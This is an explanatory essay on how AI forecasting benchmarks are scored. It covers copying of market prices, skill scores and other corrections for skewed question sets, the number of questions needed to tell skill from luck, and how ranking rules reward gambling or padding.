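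An AI system can still copy the market price when the prompt leaves it out. Paleka and colleagues point out that crowd forecasts may be in a model's training data or its search results. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons on the site. The Bridgewater team blocked the largest prediction markets during searches, but prices also appear elsewhere. Good Judgment notes that the AI system in the *Financial Times* test on interest rates cited Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices.

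Separate leaderboards for models with and without access to market prices at least show what models can do unaided. But ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard also excludes search, so it leaves out the strongest systems. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants can look up live prices just before they submit, and Good Judgment suspects that some do.

Publishing the copier's score is easier, and it works even when nobody knows how a system reached its forecasts. It takes one extra line on the leaderboard and shows readers which entries beat the copier. It doesn't change anyone's rank, so a competition that pays for independent research would still need to hide the price or reward the information each forecaster adds to it.

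### When copying is good forecasting

Someone who needs the best available probability has no reason to object to a forecaster that uses the market price, because a good market combines the knowledge of many people. The Bridgewater system's score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 with access to the price, and penalising it for using the price would reward worse forecasts.

But even that person has no use for a forecaster that only copies the price, because they can read the price for free. Forecasts are worth paying for when they improve on the market or when no market exists, and Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A forecaster that depends on prices has nothing to copy on other questions. When ForecastBench's baseline models weren't given prices, they were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, although they also couldn't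 search for information. The Bridgewater system could search, and it beat the market on its 76 questions without seeing the price.

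## How can a benchmark stop a skewed question set from rewarding trivial forecasts?

Organisers can change the scoring or the questions. Several popular scoring corrections make a question's weight depend on how it resolved, which lets forecasters gain by misreporting what they believe. Corrections fixed before anyone knows the outcomes avoid this problem, but each still rewards some trivial forecasts.

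### Printing trivial forecasts beside the models

The easiest correction is to add a row for a baseline forecast to the results table. Li and colleagues include a constant forecast at the base rate, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* includes the market price. With a Brier score of 0.187, the market price ranks third in a table with 23 model entries, behind two settings of GPT-5 at 0.184 and 0.187. The paper's other baseline is random guessing, which scores 0.25 and is much easier to beat.

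A constant forecast set to the base rate of the results has a small advantage over entrants, who couldn't know that rate in advance. On *N* independent questions, hindsight improves its expected score by a fraction 1/*N*, or 1% on 100 questions. The previous round's base rate is fairer, but it can be badly wrong when the questions' outcomes are correlated. In Kevin Murphy's ForecastBench sample, 25% of the conflict questions resolved "yes" in one round and none did in the next. Forecasting 25% again would have given a Brier score of 0.0625, while forecasting 0% would have given a perfect score of 0. A benchmark can easily report both constant forecasts.

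Adding a leaderboard row for a trivial strategy doesn't change anyone's rank, and it exposes only the strategies that the organisers thought of. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, a row for "always 35%" would not have shown how well a forecaster could do by memorising nine rates, one for each question template. The organisers would have needed a second row to show that.

### The Brier skill score

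A skill score puts the comparison into the number itself:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / *b*(1 − *b*)

A benchmark can rescale Brier scores so that a constant forecast at the base rate *b* gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. The rescaled score is 1 − Brier/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *b*(1 − *b*) is the Brier score of the constant forecast. A Brier score of 0.08 on a set with 10% "yes" answers becomes 1 − 0.08/0.09, or 0.11. A Brier score of 0.16 on a set with 40% "yes" answers is twice as high, which is worse before rescaling, but it becomes 1 − 0.16/0.24, or 0.33.

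Here are the best AI scores on the four question sets compared earlier:

| Question set | Best AI Brier score | Constant at the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, late 2025 | 0.026 | 0.109 | 0.76 |
| ForecastBench dataset questions, late 2025 | 0.139 | 0.228 | 0.39 |
| Generated questions, Bosse and colleagues | 0.134 | 0.207 | 0.35 |
| Polymarket questions since mid-2025, Li and colleagues | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |

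The second and third rows change places because the generated questions had a lower base rate. The first row calls for caution because the market price alone has a skill score of 0.69 on those questions, so a high score against the base rate can come entirely from copying that price.

Dividing by a small number also makes the score unstable. If one of 100 questions resolves "yes", a single 90% forecast on a question that resolves "no" adds 0.0081 to the Brier score and lowers the skill score by 0.82. On a balanced set, the same mistake lowers the skill score by 0.03. If no question resolves "yes", as with the ten RAND questions in Kevin Murphy's sample, the skill score is undefined.

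### How a skill score can reward dishonesty

*GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, takes the base rate in the formula from the same evaluation set that it scores. The divisor then depends on the outcomes, so the skill score is no longer proper.

Suppose that in a round of 100 questions either five or 15 will resolve "yes", with equal chances, and a forecaster can't tell the questions apart. Its honest answer to each is 10%. The skill score's divisor is 0.0475 if five resolve "yes" and 0.1275 if 15 do, so errors count almost three times as much in the round with fewer "yes" answers. The forecaster therefore does best by leaning towards that case and answering 7.7%, which has an expected skill score of −0.029, against −0.036 for the honest 10%.

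The incentive to misreport probabilities shrinks as the number of independent questions grows, because the share of "yes" answers becomes predictable. With 100 independent questions that each have a 10% chance of "yes", the best-scoring forecast is about 9%. The incentive matters more on benchmarks with questions whose outcomes are correlated, and hardly matters for a weather model scored over the whole globe.

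Fixing the reference forecast in advance is not enough. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) takes its reference forecast, a one-in-three chance of above-normal conditions, from weather records for 1981 to 2010, but it still divides by the Brier score that this forecast earns on the actual outcomes. In the example with five or 15 "yes" answers, a fixed reference of 10% would have divisors of 0.05 and 0.13, and the best answer would be 7.8%. The divisor also has to be set beforehand, for example as *c*(1 − *c*) with *c* taken from earlier rounds. The skill score is then the Brier score on another scale, so forecasters can still expect the best score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

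### Winkler's asymmetric score

In *Evaluating Probabilities*, the decision analyst Robert Winkler (1994) proposed a different fix, a scoring rule that gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster its worst expected score when the true chance of an event equals the base rate. He pointed out that the usual rules are symmetric, so the worst expected score comes when the true chance is one half. On a set where 10% of events happen, the usual rules give a good score to someone who says 10% and knows nothing more, and a poor one to someone who has correctly identified a 50% event.

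Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, give the version based on the Brier score. With a reference rate *c* and a forecast *f*:

Score if "yes" = [(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *f*)²] / *D*

Score if "no" = (*c*² − *f*²) / *D*

The divisor *D* is *c*² when the forecast *f* is at or below *c*, and (1 − *c*)² when it is above. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is [(*c* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²] / *D*. An honest forecast makes the second square zero, so its expected score is never negative and is the highest possible with that divisor. A forecast on the other side of *c* from *p* changes the divisor, but its expected score is negative. The score is therefore strictly proper as long as *c* is fixed in advance.

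Winkler's score and the skill score disagree about constants. On a set with 10% "yes" answers and *c* at 10%:

| Forecast | Brier skill score | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −1.78 | −0.20 |
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0% | −0.11 | −1.00 |

Always answering 0% barely loses anything under the skill score but is heavily penalised under Winkler's.

In *PredictaBoard*, programs called assessors predict whether a language model will answer a test question correctly. A model that nearly always fails is easy to predict, so a raw Brier score flatters its assessor. Winkler's score removed that advantage. For the least accurate models, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that assessors could not get above zero. (They set *c* to each model's observed accuracy, which brings back a little of the incentive to misreport.)

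A drawback of this rule is its odd scale. With *c* at 10%, a forecast of 5% has the same expected score, 0.25, as a forecast of 55%, if each matches the event's true probability. A forecast of 1% scores −17 if the event happens. Using a single reference rate still rewards forecasters for knowing how often each type of question resolves yes. With *c* at 35% on ForecastBench's dataset questions, answering 0% to the questions about tenfold rises in conflict would have earned the maximum score of 1 on each.

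### Averaging over "yes" and "no" questions separately

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tried to cancel the skew directly. They compared Google's PaLM 2 with GleanGen, a prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees trade a play currency. They used 78 events open on August 1, 2022, just after PaLM 2's training data ended. A plain prompt beat both the market and all the more elaborate prompts on the Brier score.

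They suspected that PaLM 2 simply gave low probabilities to everything. So they computed one Brier score for the events that happened and another for those that didn't, and averaged the two. They call the result the Weighted Brier Score. The component scores imply that about 20 of the 78 events happened, which gives the two constants in the last rows:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that didn't | Weighted Brier Score |
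|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, told to consider base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Always 26% | 0.191 | 0.553 | 0.066 | 0.309 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The market now scores better than the plain prompt, as Pratt and colleagues expected. But there is a problem in the last two rows. The best constant is now 50%, and the base-rate prompt scores worse than that constant, although it clearly beats both constants on the ordinary Brier score.

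The trouble is that the weights depend on the outcome. If a question counts *w*₁ when it resolves "yes" and *w*₀ when it resolves "no", the expected penalty for a forecast *f* is:

*p* *w*₁ (1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*) *w*₀ *f*²

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

*f* = *p* *w*₁ / [*p* *w*₁ + (1 − *p*) *w*₀]

This equals *p* only when the two weights are the same. Averaging the two groups separately gives each "yes" question a weight proportional to 1/*b* and each "no" question one proportional to 1/(1 − *b*), so:

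*f* = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

On a large set with a base rate of 10%, the best reports are a long way from the truth:

| True chance | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

The score is therefore badly improper. Suppose half the questions in the set have a 5% chance of resolving yes and half have a 15% chance. A forecaster that knows each question's probability and reports it honestly scores about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to everything.

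This also weakens the conclusion about PaLM 2. The plain prompt's average forecast was 25%, almost exactly the share of events that happened, while the market's average was 33%. The weighted score rewards forecasts that are too high, so it would have favoured the market even if both sets of forecasts were equally informative.

A benchmark can still report the two component scores next to the ordinary Brier score as a diagnosis, without ranking forecasters by their average. Another option is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Pacchiardi and colleagues also report. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question, with ties counted as half. Giving every question the same forecast scores 0.5 whatever the base rate. But the AUROC ignores calibration, and it can reward a forecaster that only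 distinguishes the types of question. On the earlier set of coin tosses and 5% events, answering 50% for every toss and 5% for every other event gets an AUROC of 0.78.

### Selecting questions by outcome

Organisers can balance the questions instead of reweighting the scores. The simplest way is to wait for the results and discard questions that resolved "no" until half of those left are "yes".

Discarding "no" questions to balance the set has the same flaw as the weighted score. If the base rate is 10%, balancing keeps every "yes" question and one in nine "no" questions. A kept question whose true chance was 10% then has a 50% chance of being a "yes". The best report follows the same formula, so the table of best reports applies here too. A forecaster who honestly reports 10% on such questions will seem to greatly underestimate the chance of "yes".

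Selection also wastes questions. Balancing the 1,494 questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved "yes" or "no" would discard 622 of them. Selection is reasonable when nobody interprets the probabilities, as in Paleka and colleagues' experiment with DeBERTa, which tested whether the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

### Setting thresholds near the median

For questions about numbers, organisers can fix the base rate in advance by choosing the threshold. *QuantWeather* (2026), on rainfall forecasts several weeks ahead, states that if the threshold is the historical quantile *τ*, the event happens about 1 − *τ* of the time. A median threshold therefore gives about 50% "yes" answers, and the two-thirds quantile in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* gives about 33%. *GenCast* scores forecasts of temperatures above the 99.9th percentile, which by design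 happen about once in a thousand cases.

Choosing thresholds that give every template the same base rate removes the advantage of knowing each template's rate. Honest forecasts still score best, because nobody looks at the outcome when choosing the threshold. For example, ForecastBench could ask whether deaths in Finland will exceed their median over recent years instead of ten times their usual level. Where the median is zero, the base rate would still be low, because outcomes that tie with the median don't exceed it.

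Balancing the questions this way leaves out extremes, which are often what users care about. The balance also holds only on average. The old median is out of date if a series has a trend, and a single round can still be skewed if many series move together, like the temperatures at the French weather stations. Balanced questions can also be useless for ranking systems if they are too hard for all of them, like those about share prices.

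### Reversing the question

Organisers can balance non-numerical questions by rewording some to ask about the opposite outcome. If a coin toss decides which version each forecaster sees, about half the correct answers will be "yes" whatever happens.

Adding a reversed version of each question penalizes a forecaster that habitually says "no". Suppose each event has a 10% chance of happening and the forecaster answers 10% however the question is worded. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 on the original questions. On the reversed questions, 90% resolve "yes", so the gap of 0.8 between its forecast and that rate adds 0.8² to its score, raising it to 0.73. Its average across both versions is 0.41.

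As the earlier example of the minister showed, it does nothing to a forecaster that knows how often events happen and reads the question. For that forecaster, reversing a question turns *f* into 1 − *f* and *o* into 1 − *o*, and the squared gap between them is the same as before:

[(1 − *f*) − (1 − *o*)]² = (*f* − *o*)²

Rewording a question as its opposite tests whether a forecaster is consistent, but it doesn't change the difficulty of the question set. Any forecaster whose probabilities for the two versions add up to 100% gets exactly the same score as before.

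Choosing each event's wording at random tests PaLM 2 much better than the weighted score did. Pratt and colleagues reworded every event as its opposite and subtracted the model's answers from 100%. The average forecast for the original events rose from 25% to 40%, so the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only about 86% on average. Its Brier score worsened from 0.122 to 0.181. A benchmark that chose between the two wordings at random would have given the model an expected score of about 0.152, which is worse than the market's 0.133, so the market also beats the model under a proper score.

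The lean towards "no" is not universal. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* asked five newer models for the probability of "yes" and, separately, of "no", and averaged the first with 100% minus the second. On 100 events, this improved the Brier score of four models by 0.002 to 0.008 and worsened the fifth's by 0.007. The paper takes its results as a sign that models are overconfident about "yes". Developers can do this averaging themselves, so reversed questions mostly penalise teams that don't.

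The reworded question has to be the exact opposite of the original question, with the same deadline and the same treatment of edge cases, or both versions can resolve "no". An exact opposite can be written without knowing the outcome, unlike the altered questions that Paleka and colleagues criticised in sets built from old news.

### Scoring each kind of question against its own rate

Neither skill scores nor rewording the questions removes the reward for knowing the base rate of each kind of question. A benchmark can use these base rates as its reference by grouping questions by template or source, comparing each forecaster with each group's base rate, and then averaging across the groups.

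On the set with 50 coin tosses and 50 events with a 5% chance, a forecaster that answers 50% and 5% has a skill score of 0.25 against the overall base rate of 27.5%. Against each group's own rate, its skill score is zero, as it should be, because it uses no information about individual questions beyond their group. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, Kevin Murphy's system has a skill score of 0.39 against always answering 35% and about 0.20 against his nine rates, so a table of those rates could have supplied roughly half of its apparent skill.

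Grouping also lets organisers choose how much each subject counts. Sports made up 76% of the events in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, so its authors rescored the models on smaller samples with fewer sports events:

| Forecaster | Original mix, 816 events | 50% sports, 250 events | 25% sports, 152 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
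| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |

The five models stay in the same order, but GPT-5's score improves by 0.051 with no change in its forecasts. That improvement is larger than the original gap between GPT-5 and any other model except Llama. The margin of error on its score also nearly doubles, from 0.008 to 0.015, because most of the events are gone. Reweighting the groups would have kept all the events, though scores on the rare subjects would still have been noisy.

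Small groups are the main drawback. Only 14 of Li and colleagues' later questions were about finance, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.101 on them while Opus 4.6 scored 0.218. With so few questions, a base rate calculated from the results is also too strong a baseline, by about one part in 14. Organisers can use rates from earlier rounds where a template repeats, but questions written from news have no such history. They also have to define the groups before seeing the results, because with enough freedom to regroup the questions they could make almost any system look skilful.

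### Dropping questions that are nearly settled

A more direct approach is to remove easy questions. Bosse and colleagues had a simple forecaster answer every generated question and planned to drop those it gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but they kept them because there were so few. Outside experts who rated 149 of the questions still marked 25 as trivial or otherwise uninteresting.

A filter of this kind would remove far more of ForecastBench's market questions, half of which had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If half the questions in a set have a 2% chance of resolving yes and half have a 30% chance, the overall base rate is 16%, and the best constant forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better). Without the 2% questions, the best constant forecast's score rises to 0.21.

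A filter based on an earlier forecast or price doesn't depend on the outcome, so the score is still proper. The forecast should come from outside the competition, or entrants could influence which questions count. The main drawback is that the filter removes the cases where overconfidence does damage. One in 50 events with a 2% chance happens, but with those questions removed, a system that gave such an event 0.01% would not be penalized.

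The timing of a forecast matters as well as the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that several models beat the market well before an event resolved, but that the market overtook them in the last hours as news came in. It excludes forecasts made within three hours of resolution, on the grounds that they test access to information more than judgement.

### Weighting questions by how well they separate forecasters

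Instead of dropping questions, organisers can give them different weights. Sida Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, describes how Prophet Arena does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that someone with ability *θ* answers an item correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *d* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to probability forecasts and tried it on geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Prophet Arena fits a variant to the models' Brier scores. If every model forecasts 1% on a question, that question doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, so it gets little weight.

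The platform can then rank models by their fitted ability or by a Brier score weighted by discrimination. Sida Li reports that the two rankings agree closely in early results. In August 2025 the platform used this as an extra metric, because the fit needs many events and models. The default was the unweighted Brier score, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also uses for its main ranking.

A question's weight can depend on how it resolved, because the weights are fitted to scores and scores depend on outcomes. Suppose the stronger models give an event 3% and the weaker ones 15%. If the event doesn't happen, the stronger models score better, and the question appears to discriminate well. If it does happen, the weaker models score better, and the question looks like noise. Surprising outcomes may therefore get less weight. If a "yes" counted half as much as a "no", the best report for an event with a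 true probability of 10% would be 5.3%. The weighting could then reward low forecasts, which it was meant to prevent. Estimating the weights from earlier questions of the same type would avoid this.

### Questions with more than two answers

Splitting a contest into yes/no questions adds many "no" answers, so organisers can score the contest as a single question instead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* keeps the split, with 72,136 yes/no markets for 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event. To stop events with many markets from dominating, it averages the Brier score within each event and then gives every event equal weight.

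That only partly fixes the problem. A forecast that gives every team an equal chance still scores 0.032 in a contest between 30 teams, against 0.25 in a contest between two. If the benchmark sums the squared errors over all the answers instead of averaging them, the same forecast scores 1 − 1/*k* with *k* teams, which is 0.97 for 30 teams and 0.5 for two, so its score gets worse as the number of teams grows.

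Whether a benchmark sums or averages scores across contestants affects how much it rewards knowledge. Suppose a forecaster correctly works out that one of 20 contestants has a 50% chance of winning and the others are equally likely to win. Compared with giving everyone 5%, this improves the expected summed score by 0.21 and the expected averaged score by 0.011. Under averaging, a large contest therefore hardly affects the ranking of forecasters.

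A benchmark can avoid choosing a single threshold by asking numeric questions, where the forecaster gives a probability distribution over all values. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a proper score covers whole distributions, so an honest forecast can still earn the best expected score. *QuantWeather* uses several thresholds instead, dividing rainfall into bins at historical quantiles so that each bin is about equally likely and none is a safe guess.

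These formats still allow trivial forecasts. For a numeric question, the trivial forecast is usually the latest value with a typical spread around it, and for a contest it is the favourite or the incumbent. Numeric scores also allow new exploits, such as the narrow spikes of probability that some Metaculus bots placed on whole numbers. Requiring forecasters to name the winner without a list of options makes lucky guesses rarer, but someone then has to decide whether differently worded answers match. If a language model judges the matches, its mistakes become errors in the answer key.

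### Does a balanced set measure the wrong skill?

Bosse and colleagues list both "non-extreme base rate" and "representative" as primary goals for a question set, but the two conflict because most real events that people ask about don't happen. A forecaster that learns from a balanced set to answer 50% when it is unsure will do badly on more representative questions. Knowing that most plans are delayed and most governments survive the month is part of forecasting, and a benchmark that doesn't reward this knowledge could favour systems that nobody should use.

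Balancing a question set by outcome teaches forecasters the wrong probabilities, but this objection is much weaker against thresholds set in advance. A forecaster that knows a river's usual level will give a 50% chance that the river exceeds its median level and a 1% chance that it exceeds the 99th percentile, and both answers are honest and correct. Knowing the usual level just improves its score less on the median question.

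There is also no natural base rate for a benchmark to represent. In the same countries over the same periods, ForecastBench's conflict questions resolved "yes" 0% of the time when they asked about a tenfold rise and 23% of the time when they asked about any rise. Bosse and colleagues define "representative" as requiring at least the same skills as real forecasting, so a benchmark can be representative without having the same share of "yes" answers.

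Rare events still need testing, because a system that can't tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk is dangerous to rely on. It is better to score them as a separate group and show, beside the models' scores, the score from forecasting that group's base rate on every question. Readers can then see how well a forecaster can do just by knowing how rare such events are, and a model has to beat that score to show that it knows which ones are coming.

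## How many questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

It takes about 350 questions to show that a forecaster beats the market price by 0.02 in Brier score, and it can take 1,400 to show an edge of 0.01. Those figures assume that the questions are unrelated and that about half resolve "yes". If most questions resolve the same way, the set holds less information than a balanced set of the same size, because a few rare events determine most of the score.

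### Fifteen events in 300 questions

If 300 questions each have a 5% chance of resolving "yes", about 15 of them will. A forecaster that correctly answers 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.9025 on each "yes" and 0.0025 on each "no". The 15 "yes" questions add 13.5 to its total and the other 285 add 0.7, so 5% of the questions account for 95% of the penalty.

The number of events is also partly luck. The same forecaster averages 0.0325 with 10 events and 0.0625 with 20, and neither count would be unusual.

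Luck can also put a bad forecaster ahead of a good one. Of two constant forecasts, the one closer to the actual share of "yes" answers gets the better Brier score. A forecaster that always answers 1% therefore beats one that always answers 5%, the correct probability, whenever fewer than 3% of the questions resolve "yes". Under the log score, the threshold is 2.5%.

| Questions | Expected "yes" answers | 1% wins on Brier score | Exact tie on Brier score | 1% wins on log score |
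|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 19% | none possible | 19% |
| 100 | 5 | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| 300 | 15 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

This error is easy to catch because 1% is only a fifth of the correct 5%. On 300 questions, a constant forecast of 3% still beats the correct 5% about 18% of the time and ties it another 8% of the time.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the best way to compare them is question by question. Subtract one score from the other on each question, average the differences, and work out the standard error:

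Standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of questions. If the average difference is more than about two standard errors from zero, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Pairing helps because a surprising outcome worsens both forecasters' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between two Claude models' squared errors on recent questions. At that correlation, pairing halves the standard error, as quadrupling the number of questions would.

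For a comparison with the market price, the noise has a simple formula. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark that records AI forecasts of Polymarket questions on a blockchain. They score each forecast *f* by its improvement on the price *m*:

(*m* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)² = *m*² − *f*² − 2*o*(*m* − *f*)

Only the outcome *o* is uncertain, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance. The variance of the improvement is therefore:

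4*p*(1 − *p*)(*m* − *f*)²

Suppose the price is 60% and the forecaster says 80%. The forecaster gains 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. If 80% is exactly right, the average gain is 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.16, four times as large, so one question gives almost no evidence about whether this forecaster is better than the market.

### Related questions count for less

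The standard error above assumes that the differences are independent. If two forecasters disagree about whether a war will end, one of them may gain on all ten questions about that war. For groups of *g* questions with a correlation of *r* between their differences, the effective number of questions is:

*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*)

If 300 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they are equivalent to about 81 independent questions, and the true standard error is nearly twice what the simple formula gives. ForecastBench scores also overlap because, as Dominus notes, each dataset question takes up to eight forecasts, one per resolution date, so 250 questions can produce 2,000 scores that are far from independent.

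One fix is to estimate the standard error by resampling whole groups of questions, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend when several markets depend on one election. Metaculus instead gives a question less weight in a tournament if it is highly correlated with others. With both methods, someone has to decide which questions belong together, and the links aren't always obvious in advance.

### How large an edge can a benchmark detect?

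A power analysis works out how many questions a test needs to detect a real difference of a given size. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ask for an 80% chance of detecting the edge, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The required number is then:

*n* = 6.18 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*m* − *f*)² / edge²

They assume that every event has a 50% chance and that the forecaster typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points. In the last column below, the second assumption changes, and the forecaster is assumed to be exactly right whenever it differs from the price.

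| True edge in Brier score | Questions needed, 15-point gap | Rounds of seven questions | Questions needed if the forecaster is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 | about 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 | about 620 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 | about 1,240 |

The published figures are pessimistic about how many questions it takes to detect a small edge. A forecaster that differs from the market price by 15 points and is exactly right has an edge of 0.0225. If a forecaster differs by that much but has an edge of only 0.005, much of its disagreement with the market must be mistaken, and those mistakes add noise. A more careful forecaster could have the same 0.005 edge by differing from the price by 7 points and being right, and detecting that edge would take less than a quarter as many questions.

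Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated three artificial forecasters that had information about the true probabilities. After about 350 questions, the forecasters led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the leads was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which a forecaster clearly disagrees with the price. That would make the average lead look larger but barely increase its statistical significance, because the dropped questions add almost nothing to the lead or the noise.

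Real studies are often much too small. The live test of *AIA Forecaster* against market prices used 64 questions, which by the same formula can reliably detect only edges of about 0.047 or more. *AIA Forecaster* acknowledges that 64 questions were too few to separate its system from the market, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used 100 Polymarket questions to compare five ways of organising a team of agents built on one Claude model. No pairwise difference was significant after correction for the number of tests.

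Skewed sets need even more questions. Suppose a forecaster can divide a set with 5% "yes" answers into two halves, one with an 8% chance of "yes" and the other with 2%. The odds of a "yes" are then about 4.3 times as high in the first half. It takes about 1,280 questions to show that this forecaster beats a constant forecast of 5%. A forecaster that separates a balanced set equally well, with the same odds ratio, needs about 180. The skewed set needs more because rare events reduce the noise on each question but reduce the forecaster's average advantage by a larger factor.

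### Why first place rewards gambling

More questions don't help if they all depend on the same event. As in the earlier election example, a forecaster can beat an honest rival half the time by treating that event as settled. Paleka and colleagues make the point precisely with biased coins. A hidden fair toss decides whether a whole series of coins lands heads two thirds of the time or one third. Nobody knows which, so the honest forecast for each coin is 50%. Here are the expected log scores per coin:

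| Forecast of heads | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long series, because one of the two gamblers beats it whichever way the coins fall. Adding more coins makes this more certain.

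Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one election affects only one period. In the coin example, a gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period, a quarter of the time over two, and an eighth of the time over three. But a leaderboard with hundreds of entries may well contain a gambler that guessed right three times in a row.

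Gambling can raise a forecaster's chance of winning even when the questions are unrelated. Among 20 honest forecasters with identical skill, each has a one in 20 chance of finishing first. If one of them instead answers 100% to a question that is really a coin toss, its expected Brier score on that question worsens by 0.25. But it finishes first about half the time, provided the others' scores are close together.

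*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* measures the effect by simulating small tournaments. A perfect forecaster, which knows the true distribution behind each of five numeric questions, competes against 30 others. It reaches the top three only 13.5% of the time, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Distorting one of its forecasts raises that to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. These gains come from the best of many distortions tried, so luck probably inflates them a little. After about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helps much less.

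Another of its simulations has 35 forecasters answer ten yes/no questions. The most likely to reach the top five are skilled forecasters that take the question closest to 50% and move their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters are the least likely, even less likely than unskilled forecasters, whose large errors sometimes improve their scores by luck.

### Sums, averages and padding

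A ranking by average score favours forecasters that answered few questions, because small samples produce more extreme averages. When Metaculus ranked its human forecasters this way, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40.

Metaculus therefore ranks bots in its tournaments by the sum of their peer scores. It reports that in spring 2026, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. The overall winner's average had a margin of error of 3.7 points on 288 questions. With the same spread of scores, the margin on 51 questions would be about nine points.

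But a summed score rewards answering more questions as well as accuracy. In the same tournament, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on 228 questions and finished fifth, behind two bots that averaged 16.9 and 16.0 but answered nearly every question. The bot in 41st place, futuresearch, may also have been better than its rank. FutureSearch (2026) later reported that its agent was leading the summer tournament, although the company may have improved the agent in between.

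Summing scores also encourages forecasters to answer questions they know nothing about. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves this for relative Brier scores. The crowd's average forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, so a forecaster that copies the average forecast gains on every question where the members disagree. Averaging scores instead rewards forecasters for skipping hard questions.

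Metaculus ranks forecasters for medals by average peer score, but if someone has fewer than 40 questions, it adds questions scored 0 until they have 40. Someone who averages +50 on four questions therefore ends up with +5 and ranks below someone who averages +20 on 40 questions.

This removes the worst flukes without a hard cutoff, but luck still affects the rankings. If people's scores vary as much as the winning bot's did, an average over 40 questions has a margin of error of about ten points. Once a forecaster has answered 40, the incentive to avoid difficult questions also returns. Metaculus admits that strategic users may skip difficult ones, and has considered letting people choose beforehand which questions count.

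### Prizes without a cliff

When only the top three win prizes, a tiny difference in score can be worth a lot of money. Metaculus avoids this by basing prizes on squared scores. With the spring totals, the winning bot would earn about 6% more than the runner-up and 35% more than the bot in fourth place.

Squaring total scores still favours risk, but mostly for weak forecasters. If the spring winner doubled the variance of its scores without changing its average, its expected squared total would rise by about 1%. For a bot averaging five points with the same spread, the rise would be about 12%. A bot with a total near zero has even more reason to take risks, because a negative total earns nothing, the same as a total of zero.

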